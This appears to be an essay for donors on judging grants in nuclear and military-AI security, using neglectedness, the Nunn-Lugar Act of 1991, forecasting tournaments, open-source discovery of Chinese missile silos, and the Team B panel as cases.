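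But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, which probably don't hold where there is a political veto, such as Putin's opposition to nuclear cuts. Money for an agreement that doesn't need Russia's consent could still be useful, so the donor has to ask whether the veto blocks the goal or only one way of reaching it.

Donors can also misread why other funders left a field. When SoGive, a charity that advises donors, asked experts about the gap the MacArthur Foundation left in nuclear security, a minority thought the foundation had left because its grants achieved too little. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge replied that the critical evaluation of MacArthur's grants covered only one campaign, to reduce the world's reliance on plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and that the evaluators had warned readers not to apply their findings to the whole field.

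#### Other people who choose well

Suppose that every donor wants the same things, is well informed and gives each dollar where it will do the most good. If a dollar did more good in field A than in field B, donors would move money to A until a dollar did equal good in both, which means k/R would be equal too. If A then has $300 million and B has $30 million, that is because doubling the effort in A does ten times as much good, and a new donor gains nothing by choosing the smaller field. A field with no money at all would probably be a worse place to give than either.

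Donors are not fully informed, but they often know something that a newcomer doesn't, so a lack of funding is some evidence against a project. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away, and it considers not caring about the outcome an important one. If a donor cares about something ten times as much as most people do, work on it should do about ten times as much good by that donor's standards.

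This reply is convincing in the case of governments, which have much less reason to value foreigners or people who will be alive in a century than to value their own soldiers. A government may not even spend money in its own country's best interest. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told 80,000 Hours that rivalry between the Navy, Army and Air Force affects American military spending far more than broad strategy does. So a study of how to avoid an accidental war may be excellent even if the Pentagon has not funded it.

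The reply is much less convincing when the other donors share one's goals. If Coefficient Giving, Longview and Founders Pledge have all turned down a proposal to study accidental war, a new donor should assume there may be something wrong with it and ask them why. Sometimes the reason won't count against the proposal, as when Good Ventures declines a project that Coefficient considers outstanding.

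#### Misleading comparisons

Almost any field looks neglected when compared with something expensive enough. Todd pointed out that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times the $30 million that philanthropists spend each year on nuclear security. The comparison is a memorable way to show how small that sum is, but it doesn't help a donor estimate what the next $1 million would do. *everything is neglected*, a 2026 post on the same forum, argues that donors should compare a field only with others they might support, and that narrower comparisons are generally better.

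Narrow definitions can also mislead. "AI in the armed forces" receives tens of billions of dollars, whereas "rules for American and Chinese drone ships in the South China Sea" may receive a few hundred thousand. A fundraiser who uses the second description makes the problem look about 100,000 times more neglected. That figure is valid only if the fundraiser also narrows the scale, counting the harm from collisions between drone ships rather than from AI in war generally. 80,000 Hours stresses that scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem.

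It also assumes that any problem, however obscure, receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search has found less. That is a good rule for military subjects because some of the relevant work is secret.

### From a budget to a task

Some critics question whether to measure neglectedness at all. A short post collected on the forum's *Cause prioritization* page half-jokingly calls the concept a disaster for effective altruism. The post supports using neglectedness to scan thousands of possible causes, but argues that it is often easier to assess what more money would do than to infer this from how much others spend. Grilo would also rather estimate the cost-effectiveness of several promising projects and combine the results.

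Todd replied that a broad assessment is more robust, and more useful for plans that take years. Someone who spends five years becoming an expert on drone warfare will probably find that the best projects have changed by then. So a student choosing a career has good reason to look at the whole field, but a donor with $200,000 to give this year has much less need to, and can do better with three steps.

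Neglectedness is easier to measure when the task is defined narrowly. "Reduce the risk of AI in war" is too broad, because nearly every defence office could say it already does that. "Draft rules for what American and Chinese uncrewed ships should do when they meet, in a form both navies could accept" is narrow enough to check whether anyone is doing it. The existing memorandum between the two countries seems to leave out such ships, so there is at least a gap to fill.

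Even a crowded field can contain neglected tasks. Matthew Gentzel, who works on nuclear grants at Longview, wrote in a review printed with Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023) that preventing nuclear war was relatively well covered within nuclear policy, but that people with neglected expertise could still make progress on it. He thought polarised politics, secrecy and bad incentives in government agencies often hide these opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* similarly describes a shortage of experts who understand both international politics and the risks of advanced AI.

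The donor should identify the people who are paid to work on the task and ask each of them how much of their time goes to it. For the drone ships, these people might include naval lawyers, diplomats who handle maritime talks with China, and the staff of a few think tanks. Dividing a budget by a salary is not enough. 80,000 Hours divided its $1 billion estimate for nuclear risk by a salary of $50,000 and got 20,000 workers, but that calculation does not show what any of them do.

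Suppose two government lawyers, who each cost $200,000 a year, spend a fifth of their time on a subject, and a think tank has a $200,000 grant to work on it. Known spending is $280,000. If the donor has not searched thoroughly, or suspects that a classified team exists, assuming a total of $1 million is safer. By the formula, this cuts the estimated value of the next dollar by 72 percent, so the subject may be less neglected than the known spending suggests.

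A donor can gauge neglectedness by asking a think tank what it would do with another $100,000, and then with another $1 million, since some work has a minimum cost. The think tank might say that $100,000 would pay for another conference, while $1 million would let it hire a naval lawyer who reads Chinese. The donor should also ask officials the same question. If they would like to do the work but have no authority to spend money on it, even a very large defence budget is not a reason to withhold a grant. If they have already hired someone who starts in March, a private grant would probably add little.

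Grant applicants have a reason to describe an exciting use for the money. The donor can compare their plans with what they did the last time their budget grew, and ask another funder which of their proposals it rejected. If a think tank says it would hire a lawyer but spent its last $100,000 of unrestricted money on a conference, the donor should expect another conference or make the grant conditional on hiring the lawyer.

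## Whether it would have happened anyway: the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991

Donors who argue that a small grant can redirect a large security budget most often cite the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped secure and destroy Soviet nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy began its essay on AI grants with the story and said that such cases help inspire its giving, though it added that it was not comparing AI with stray warheads. Several participants have left accounts, and people who have studied those accounts still disagree about how much the foundations' money changed.

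### The study and the law

The foundations began funding work on nuclear risk long before the crisis. The Carnegie Corporation, under its president David Hamburg, began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. The two foundations paid researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford to study how the superpowers could reduce nuclear dangers together. They also paid for meetings where those researchers got to know senators and Soviet experts. Most of what follows about the foundations comes from the historian Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), which surveys the evidence on what philanthropy contributed.

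In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup and briefly held Mikhail Gorbachev captive. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest and flew on to Moscow. He asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal while he was captive, and Gorbachev did not answer. Nunn went home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet Union guard its weapons.

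Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, wanted to send $1 billion in humanitarian aid. Nunn and Aspin combined their plans and added them to the annual defence bill while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions. Andrew Newman's doctoral thesis, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2001), describes their bad timing. The country was in recession, the House had just voted down a foreign aid bill, and a Democrat who campaigned on domestic problems had won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania that Republicans had expected to keep. Members complained that neither chamber had debated the idea. The Bush administration did nothing to defend it, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on November 13.

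Six days later, Hamburg brought three researchers to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study from a task force funded by Carnegie and MacArthur. It examined nuclear command and control, which means the people, rules and systems through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Carter and his colleagues argued that no such system could stay reliable while the society around it fell apart.

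After the meeting, Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with three Senate aides. On November 21 he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On November 25 the Senate voted 86 to 8 to spend $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Negotiators cut the sum to $400 million, and President George H. W. Bush signed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* on December 12. The act let the president move up to that amount out of existing Pentagon accounts but provided no new money.

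### What the programme achieved

According to Open Philanthropy, the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 nuclear warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites by 2013. A count up to 2009 also included 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) shows how many long-range warheads were at stake, based on newly declassified documents.

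These totals do not measure the programme's counterfactual impact, because Russia had agreed to destroy many of the same missiles under arms control treaties. The Pentagon described its aid as helping Russia to meet the treaty limits sooner than it could alone. In the first five years, Russian officials also refused American help with taking warheads apart. Newman notes that thousands of shorter-range weapons, scattered across fourteen of the fifteen Soviet republics, went back to Russia quickly without the programme. Many people had feared that these smaller weapons would be the easiest to steal.

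Some critics thought the programme was a mistake. In March 1996 Rich Kelly argued in a paper for the Cato Institute, which favours smaller government, that it had become a Pentagon bureaucracy that achieved very little for its money. He thought projects such as housing for former Soviet officers did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Worse, he argued, American aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. He wanted Congress to stop funding the programme.

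Kelly's first complaint was soon out of date, because the last nuclear weapons left Belarus within the year. Nunn had already said in 1995 that the two sides had taken 2,500 strategic warheads off their launchers and found work for some 5,000 Soviet weapons specialists. But he was counting what had happened during the programme, whereas Kelly was counting what its money had bought.

The complaint about Chechnya is harder to dismiss. If Moscow would have paid to destroy its old missiles anyway, American money for that purpose displaced Russian spending and in effect subsidised the Russian army. Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister for atomic energy, had told senators that his country had neither the money nor the facilities to store and dismantle its surplus weapons. If that was true, there was little displacement, but he was asking for money at the time. Newman thought the criticism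 could not be ruled out but found it unpersuasive, because the programme destroyed weapons that threatened the United States and Americans could verify their destruction.

A more recent doubt concerns Ukraine. Bill Clinton, who persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having done so. Anyone who agrees with Clinton or with Kelly should give the Harvard study less credit, because any part it played in causing a bad law counts against it.

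### What changed in twelve days

The main evidence for the study's influence is how quickly the Senate changed its position. A plan to spend Pentagon money on Soviet weapons had no chance of passing on November 13, but it passed by a margin of 78 votes on November 25. Carter gave two briefings between those dates. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had ever seen in the Senate. Soskis observes that several authors treat the failed bill almost as the control in an experiment.

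The failed first attempt is a poor control for the second, because so much else changed between them. The money for destroying Soviet weapons was half of the original $1 billion. Richard Lugar, a respected Republican, was now a sponsor. The sponsors had learned to present the plan as a way of protecting Americans rather than as foreign aid. David Boren, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard alarming reports from American intelligence and from a former ambassador to Moscow, and called for a truce between the parties on the bill. Senators also bargained at the breakfast on November 21. Carter and William Perry later wrote that not every senator there was moved by the nuclear danger alone, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the deals.

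It is also impossible to count the senators who switched. Soskis writes that several who had voted against the Nunn-Aspin plan changed their votes, but Nunn recalled that there had been no vote on it, only loud opposition on the floor. So historians can't tell how the Senate would have divided two weeks before its November 25 vote.

The Senate also voted 87 to 7 for a separate $200 million to fly food and medicine to the Soviet Union, which was one more vote in favor than the weapons money received. Critics had attacked this sort of aid in the first plan, and Carter's study of nuclear command and control offered much less reason to vote for it than for the weapons money. A general change of mood, or the support of trusted senators from both parties, would explain both results. Carter's briefing might also explain both, since the senators at the breakfast had agreed to propose the two measures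 together, but the food vote makes it harder to believe that the details of his study were decisive.

#### What the participants said

In a 1995 speech, Nunn said that Carter's report had an "astounding effect". The remark is the most quoted evidence in the case, partly because politicians seldom give professors so much credit. But Nunn was speaking at a White House forum on how science and technology could make the world more stable, and he began by thanking Jane Wales, who had run Carnegie's grants in this field. He also misremembered the dates, placing the collapse of the first plan in late September and Carter's report in early November, though they were less than a week apart.

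Nunn told the story differently in an interview with Mariana Budjeryn, published in *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017). He said that he and his staff had worked out what became the Nunn-Lugar bill on the flight home from Moscow, more than two months before Carter's briefing. He did not mention the study, although Budjeryn was a fellow at the Harvard centre that had produced it. She had asked about his travels, not his sources, so the omission proves little, but it weakens the 1995 speech as evidence that the idea came from Harvard.

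Nunn had worried about nuclear accidents long before 1991. When he visited an American nuclear site in Germany in the mid-1970s, a guard slipped him a note asking him to come to the barracks, where he learned of drug use and demoralisation among the troops protecting the weapons. Later he asked the head of Strategic Air Command whether either superpower could tell who had fired a single missile at it. After six months' work, he was told that the Americans were fair at this and the Soviets much worse. Nunn concluded that the United States would be safer if its enemy had better warning systems. By 1991 he needed little persuading from a professor that Soviet weaknesses were an American problem.

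His staff also needed little persuading. Carter and Perry, who had reason to emphasize their own role, wrote that the senators and their aides were already working on a similar plan when the researchers arrived.

Aspin is in one respect a better witness to the study's influence than Nunn, because he spoke before he had much time to forget or embellish. He referred to the study's positive impact at a hearing on December 13, 1991, the day after Bush signed the law. Newman, who interviewed Carter and several congressional aides, still judged the study's exact influence on members of Congress unclear. He thought it probably strengthened the resolve of those who already favoured helping and won over some who were undecided.

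#### The Soviet visitors

Lugar's account gives the main role to outsiders from another country. According to Sara Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 doctoral thesis Soskis summarises, Lugar wrote in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. Four Soviet visitors came to Washington in the autumn of 1991 to ask for help. Mikhailov, who was responsible for the warheads, told a group of senators that his country would have to destroy 15,000 of them, "plus or minus 5,000".

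How much Mikhailov's warning explains depends on when he gave it, and accounts differ. Kutchesfahani dates it to about October 24. If she is right, senators had known for almost three weeks when they let the first plan die, so his warning was not enough by itself. Newman places the visits a few days after the plan collapsed, which would make them a rival to Carter's briefing as an explanation for the change. Nunn and Lugar wrote that Mikhailov's visit to Lugar coincided with the briefing. Mikhailov may well have met senators more than once, in which case all three accounts could be right.

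The rival explanations, Nunn's experience and the Soviet warnings, were partly connected to the foundations. Nunn remembered the Budapest conference as a Carnegie event, though he was not certain. His earlier account with Lugar calls it an Aspen Institute conference, and Carnegie and MacArthur paid for Aspen seminars that brought legislators and scholars together. Nunn's friend Andrei Kokoshin, who invited him on to Moscow and was later one of the four Soviet visitors, worked at an institute there that belonged to Carnegie's research consortium. Treating Nunn's experience and the Soviet warnings as separate causes may therefore understate the foundations' influence.

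That would shift the credit from the study to the years of meetings before it. It would also make the claim much harder to test, because Nunn knew many Soviet officials through his committee and exchanges between parliaments.

### Following the chain

Political scientists have a method for investigating single cases, called *process tracing*. The investigator writes down every step by which the supposed cause could have led to the result, and then looks for evidence that would exist if the step had happened but probably not otherwise. Police work is similar. A suspect who was in another city cannot have done it, while a suspect whose fingerprints are on the safe has some explaining to do. For the Nunn-Lugar Act, the chain from grant to law would run roughly like this:

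- The foundations paid for research that would not otherwise have existed.
- The researchers reached senators before the vote.
- They improved the bill, or changed enough minds to matter.
- Without those changes, Congress would have passed the law later or not at all.

Nobody doubts that the researchers reached the senators, which already makes Nunn-Lugar better supported than most think tanks' claims of influence. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether the research needed the foundations' support. Soskis could not determine whether Harvard and the other institutions would have supported some version of it themselves. A former Harvard staff member told Kutchesfahani that Nunn's interest had sped up the study and sharpened its focus, so the senator also influenced the researchers.

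The texts of the two bills are better evidence than anyone's memory. The first bill, which failed, already offered help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons, along with humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories, environmental cleanup and housing for officers. The final law kept the help with weapons, dropped most of the rest and added verifiable safeguards against proliferation, a central concern of the Harvard study. Most of the programme was therefore in the failed bill before Carter briefed anyone. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, credits a Harvard and Stanford team with conceiving the whole approach in 1990 and 1991. That may be true of the general idea of cooperating on nuclear security, but it overstates the team's contribution to the law's text.

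The researchers probably had more influence on what came after the Act. In March 1992, Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Hamburg, Carter, Perry and four senators. Congress then restored factory conversion, cleanup and housing to the programme. Under Clinton, Carter became an assistant secretary of defence responsible for the programme, and Perry became secretary of defence. Nunn told Budjeryn that the programme gained real momentum only once Clinton was president and Perry took a personal interest. If so, the foundations may have done as much good by preparing two future officials as by paying for the study, though Perry had served in the Pentagon before and might well have returned anyway.

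Process tracing is good at exposing a false story. If Carter had first met the senators in December, his briefing could not have caused a vote in November. The method is much worse at showing whether the law would have passed without him, because no records can show what would have happened if he had stayed at Harvard that November. It also depends on people telling the truth about private conversations. None of the people Newman interviewed would let him quote them by name, and every published account omits the bargaining at the breakfast table. An investigator who starts with the grant is also likely to find a path from it to the law even if the grant made no difference, because Washington is small and most of the people involved had met at conferences.

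### What an earlier law is worth

Soskis concluded that Nunn might have got a similar bill through without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. He thought the time saved might have determined whether nuclear material was secure. If that is right, the foundations mainly sped up the bill, and the value of doing so depends on how much harm the delay would have caused.

An invented example shows how to estimate this. Give the law that Congress passed in 1991 a value of 1. Suppose that without the study there was a 20 percent chance of the same law at the same time, a 60 percent chance of getting it a year late, when it would have been worth only 80 percent as much, and a 20 percent chance of never getting it. The expected value without the study is

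(0.2 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.68

and the study therefore adds 1 − 0.68, or 0.32. Of this, 0.12 comes from avoiding the delay and 0.20 from avoiding the chance of no law at all. So almost two-thirds of the study's value rests on the possibility that Congress would never have acted, which is the hardest of the three to judge.

Changing the assumptions changes the answer by a factor of about three.

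| Chances without the study (on time / a year late / never) | Value of a law a year late | Added by the study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% / 55% / 5% | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Someone impressed by Nunn's determination and his staff's earlier drafting will prefer the last row. Congress legislated on the subject again in 1992, which makes "never" look unlikely, although by then it was expanding an existing programme.

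The effect of passing the law a year later depends partly on what the government did in the first year. *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, reported in July 1992 that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to any project. Nunn said the start was slow because executive agencies tend to give low priority to ideas that come from Congress, the Pentagon had to cut something else to find the money, and the new countries could barely govern themselves. If officials had used the extra year to prepare, the later law might have delayed most of the work by only a few months.

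On the other hand, the money may have been useful before anyone spent it. Nunn thought that Russian officials took more care of their weapons once they knew help was coming. American officials were also negotiating with the Russians throughout those months, and would have had much less to offer without the law. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the first framework agreement in June 1992.

Delay does the most harm when an opportunity might disappear. Belarus gave up the last of its nuclear weapons in November 1996, and its president, Alexander Lukashenko, has since spoken several times of possibly reversing its non-nuclear status. If the whole process had run a year later, he might have stopped it while Belarus still had weapons. A one-year delay could then have lasted decades, and a flat 20 percent discount would be far too small.

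#### From the study to the grant

The grant may have added less than the study did, because Harvard might have produced the study without Carnegie's money. If there was an even chance that it would have produced an equally good study on time, the grant added only half of 0.32, or 0.16. This matters most to a donor who wants to copy the example, because well-known professors at rich universities are among the people most likely to find money elsewhere.

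The return also depends on which costs the donor includes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law did $400 million more good than the Pentagon would otherwise have done with the money. The study's share is 0.32 × $400 million, or $128 million. If the donor counts only a $500,000 research grant, the return is 256 to 1. But Carter met the senators through a network that the foundations had spent years building, and anyone who credits its meetings with making the briefing possible should also count what they cost. If the network cost $40 million to build, the return is about 3 to 1, although the network presumably produced other benefits.

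These calculations also assume that the law was certain to pass once the study existed, which is reasonable only in hindsight. In 1990 nobody at Carnegie could have known that a coup would make the subject urgent. If the chance of such an opportunity was one in ten, the study's expected value when the foundation paid for it was 0.032. Donors who look only at grants that happened to be well timed will overestimate the value of their next one.

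### Sharing the credit

According to the former Harvard staff member whom Kutchesfahani interviewed, Congress might have had nothing to put in the bill without the study, and the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators' skill. The staff member also said that the two groups might never have met without the relationships they had already formed.

If the study, the senators and the network were each necessary, the law would not have passed without any one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of 1, the full value of the law. Each figure is correct on that assumption, but the three add up to 3, and there was only one law. If Carnegie, Harvard and Nunn's office each claimed the law's full value in their annual reports, a reader who added up the reports would count that value three times.

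The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing joint credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the value added when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Three contributors can join in six orders. Since all three are necessary, the law passes only when the last one joins, and each joins last in two of the six orders. Each therefore gets a third of the credit.

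Donors need both numbers because the right one to use depends on what the other donors will do. Suppose the law is worth $90 million and each of the three would have to spend $40 million. Looking at counterfactual impact alone, each would expect to secure $90 million of good for $40 million. If they all go ahead, they spend $120 million and lose $30 million. They could have avoided this by comparing the $40 million each would spend with the Shapley value of $30 million each. But if two of the three are certain to spend the money anyway, the third should join them, since another $40 million secures the full $90 million of good. A donor who stayed out because a third of the credit was worth only $30 million would prevent the law from passing.

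The Harvard study was probably less essential than this example assumes. Suppose instead that the senators were necessary, but that either Carter's briefing or the Soviet visitors' warnings would have been enough to convince their colleagues. The study's counterfactual impact is then zero, and so is the visitors', even though the senators needed one or the other. The Shapley value handles this better because it averages over the six orders in which the three could have joined. The study makes the difference only when the senators join first and the study second, so it gets a sixth of the credit. The visitors also get a sixth, and the senators get the remaining two-thirds.

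The rule doesn't determine whom to list as contributors, though, and that choice can change the answer considerably. If Carnegie and Carter count separately, the first example has four necessary contributors, each with a quarter of the credit. Together the two then get half the credit, compared with a third when they counted as one contributor, "the study." The men who held Gorbachev captive were arguably necessary too, but nobody wants to give them a share.

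Neither measure gives the marginal value of another dollar. Another dollar spent on a second Harvard study of the same warheads might have had almost no value.

### Judging advocacy while it is under way

A funder supporting similar work today can collect better evidence than historians have for 1991. The most useful and cheapest step is to write down, before officials decide anything, what the funder expects them to do without the grant, with probabilities, and to ask someone outside the project to do the same. A forecast from October 1991 that Nunn had a 60 percent chance of passing a bill within a year would be better evidence now than any speech from 1995.

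Carter and the Senate aides were working on similar schemes, so dated drafts would also help. With copies of what each side had written by November 18, a historian could probably determine quickly what the researchers added to the text. An evaluator should also talk to people who have no stake in the grant. In this case, the senators most worth interviewing were those who disliked the first plan and attended the breakfast on November 21. The published accounts rely mainly on the sponsors, their aides and the researchers, who were all on the winning side.

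Such checks have drawbacks. A senator may stop confiding in an adviser who reports every conversation to a foundation, and Carter was in the room for the bargaining only because Nunn trusted him to keep quiet about it. If a funder renews grants only for people who can prove their influence, it will favour those who talk most about it. The funder can partly avoid this by judging a group's work over five or ten years. Hamburg's programme ran for eight years before the Soviet Union began to break up, and a strict evaluator might well have closed it before then.

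## Whether outsiders know anything that officials do not

Officials can dismiss most outside advice by pointing out that the adviser has not seen the intelligence. Whether that is a good objection depends on what the advice is about. *Technical knowledge* covers what a system can do and how it fails, for example whether an AI model can break into a computer network. *Knowledge of adversaries* covers what other countries have, what they want and what they are likely to do next. *Knowledge of agencies* covers what an agency can carry out, given its staff, contracts, legal powers and internal rivalries. A good plan for testing military AI would draw on all three, and very few people have them all.

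### The forecasting tournament

The best-known claim that outsiders understand other countries better than officials do came from a contest that the US intelligence agencies paid for. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the agencies' research funder, had five research teams compete to forecast world events. According to the government's account, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, each team recruited volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year, and sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

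The evaluator used the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the sum of the squared errors on each outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62, if it does not. Someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.5.

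The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and paid them $150 each for the first year regardless of how well they did. The researchers chose at random who received 45 minutes of training and who worked in a team, and found that both improved accuracy. They then put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

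Superforecasters pulled further ahead in their second year, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. In the first week of a question, they scored 0.25 on average, compared with 0.46 for untrained volunteers working alone (lower is better). By the last week, the scores were 0.07 and 0.26.

The project also combined its members' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards certainty, so that an average of 70 percent might become 90 percent. After two years its forecasts were about 70 percent better than IARPA's benchmark, a plain average of another group's forecasts.

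None of this compared the forecasters with officials. In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed* that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. If he was right, this result seriously weakens the argument from secrecy.

No published data support that exact claim. The agencies ran a *prediction market* on their classified network, where analysts used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened. The price of a share served as a forecast. IARPA later compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. The project's best method had an error score 34.7 percent lower than the market's, but it used forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company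 that grew out of the project, acknowledged this and admitted that the company's website had added to the confusion. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from something else.

A review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), weakened the claim further by attributing part of the gap to the way the project combined its forecasts. When the project's volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

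Even a draw between the two markets is remarkable, because only the analysts could read secret reports. But Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, pointed out that analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been guessing the price of the rouble. The tournament also needed questions that news reports could settle, which suits people who get their information from the news. A draw on questions about elections and border clashes is very weak evidence of who would better estimate the range of a secret missile.

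No one knows how accurate the official reports are. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 high-quality intelligence reports with prices in the classified prediction market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five other analysts estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The market prices were about 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates.

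Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found a serious flaw in the study, which was partly measuring its readers' own forecasting skill. Good forecasters made the reports look accurate, and poor forecasters made them look inaccurate. Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, thought the agencies should run a better-controlled trial. Friedman and Zeckhauser had already complained, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, that the agencies did not systematically score their own estimates.

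Outsiders with good forecasting records can probably match officials at predicting broad political events if someone combines their forecasts well. This does not apply to every professor who comments on China. It also does not justify funding another forecasting tournament, because the methods are public and the government already owns the results.

### Silos in the desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-west China. At the time the Pentagon thought China had about 100 intercontinental missiles in total. Eveleth had been studying Chinese missile forces with Jeffrey Lewis, and Founders Pledge later funded Lewis's project on ending nuclear wars.

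*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains how the pair found the silo field in pictures from Planet, a satellite company. Planet photographs wide areas almost every day in enough detail to show objects a few metres across. The pictures showed more than 100 large shelters, each about 3 kilometres from the next, with trenches running to what looked like launch centres. Lewis and Eveleth recognised the shelters because they had seen the same kind at a known missile training site, where parts of a silo lay outside. Sharper images would have been less useful for the search, because each covered only about 30 square miles and the silo field covered 700.

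Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists then searched outwards from Yumen and found a second field near Hami. His organisation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported that builders had put domes over at least 14 sites and cleared ground for 19 more. A US Air Force institute published the discovery of the third field on August 12, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, so that discovery was not really an outsider's.

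American commanders almost certainly knew already. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, had warned Congress in April about China's silo-based missiles. Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague, and other analysts told the Omaha World-Herald that Richard had clearly known about the sites. His warning had also prompted Kristensen and Lewis to start looking. When Korda's discovery became public, Strategic Command posted on Twitter that the public had now found what the command had been "saying all along". The title of CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) is accurate only because it refers to making the program public, rather than knowing about it.

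The analysts added evidence that anyone could check. Richard had called China's expansion "breathtaking" without publishing a picture, and a sceptic could suspect a commander of exaggerating to win money for new missiles, a motive Kristensen and Lewis did not have. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reported that the discoveries seemed to have convinced some people who had doubted the Pentagon's estimates. The Pentagon could have released commercial images itself but left that to think tanks. Richard urged the analysts to carry on, joking that he usually had to pay someone for such work.

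The public would probably have learned about the silos eventually. The Pentagon's yearly reports on China had said since 2018 that Beijing seemed to be considering silos for its newest missile. If so, the analysts started the debate some months earlier and gave it better evidence, which is useful to Congress and allied governments but of little use to Strategic Command.

Some Democrats wanted to scrap America's own land-based missiles, and Kristensen thought the discovery made this much harder to win support for. A donor who had paid for the satellite work in the hope of smaller arsenals might have been dismayed by the result.

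The pictures also did not show what the silos were for. Lewis suspected a shell game, in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an enemy would have to aim at all of them. The United States had once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles on the same principle. Christopher Yeaw, who worked at a University of Nebraska institute funded by Strategic Command, expected China to fill most of the silos. Eveleth took neither side. Later images showed rapid progress, but the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted that China had still not confirmed it was building silos.

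Outsiders can therefore know as much as officials about large objects in open country. They usually know less about what a rival intends, though officials may be guessing too. Military AI will be harder for outsiders to assess than silos were, because a satellite can photograph a drone factory or a data centre but cannot show how much freedom the software gives a drone to choose its targets.

### Outsiders with the secret files

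If secrecy were the main thing holding outsiders back, they would do well once they could read the files. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the agency's intelligence on Soviet forces and write their own estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B. The panel concluded that the CIA was underestimating Moscow, which most of its members had believed before they saw the files.

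Team B badly overstated Soviet strength on several points. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also reasoned in a way that would never let a lack of evidence count against a threat. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could track American submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system anyway.

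The CIA later reviewed its estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s and found that its own analysts had also exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. Team B, the outside panel, had exaggerated even more. Its defenders reply that its subject was Soviet intentions, and that it correctly said that Soviet generals planned to fight a nuclear war and not only to deter one. That is a fair point about doctrine, but a government that relies on a panel's wrong estimates of hardware will still buy the wrong weapons.

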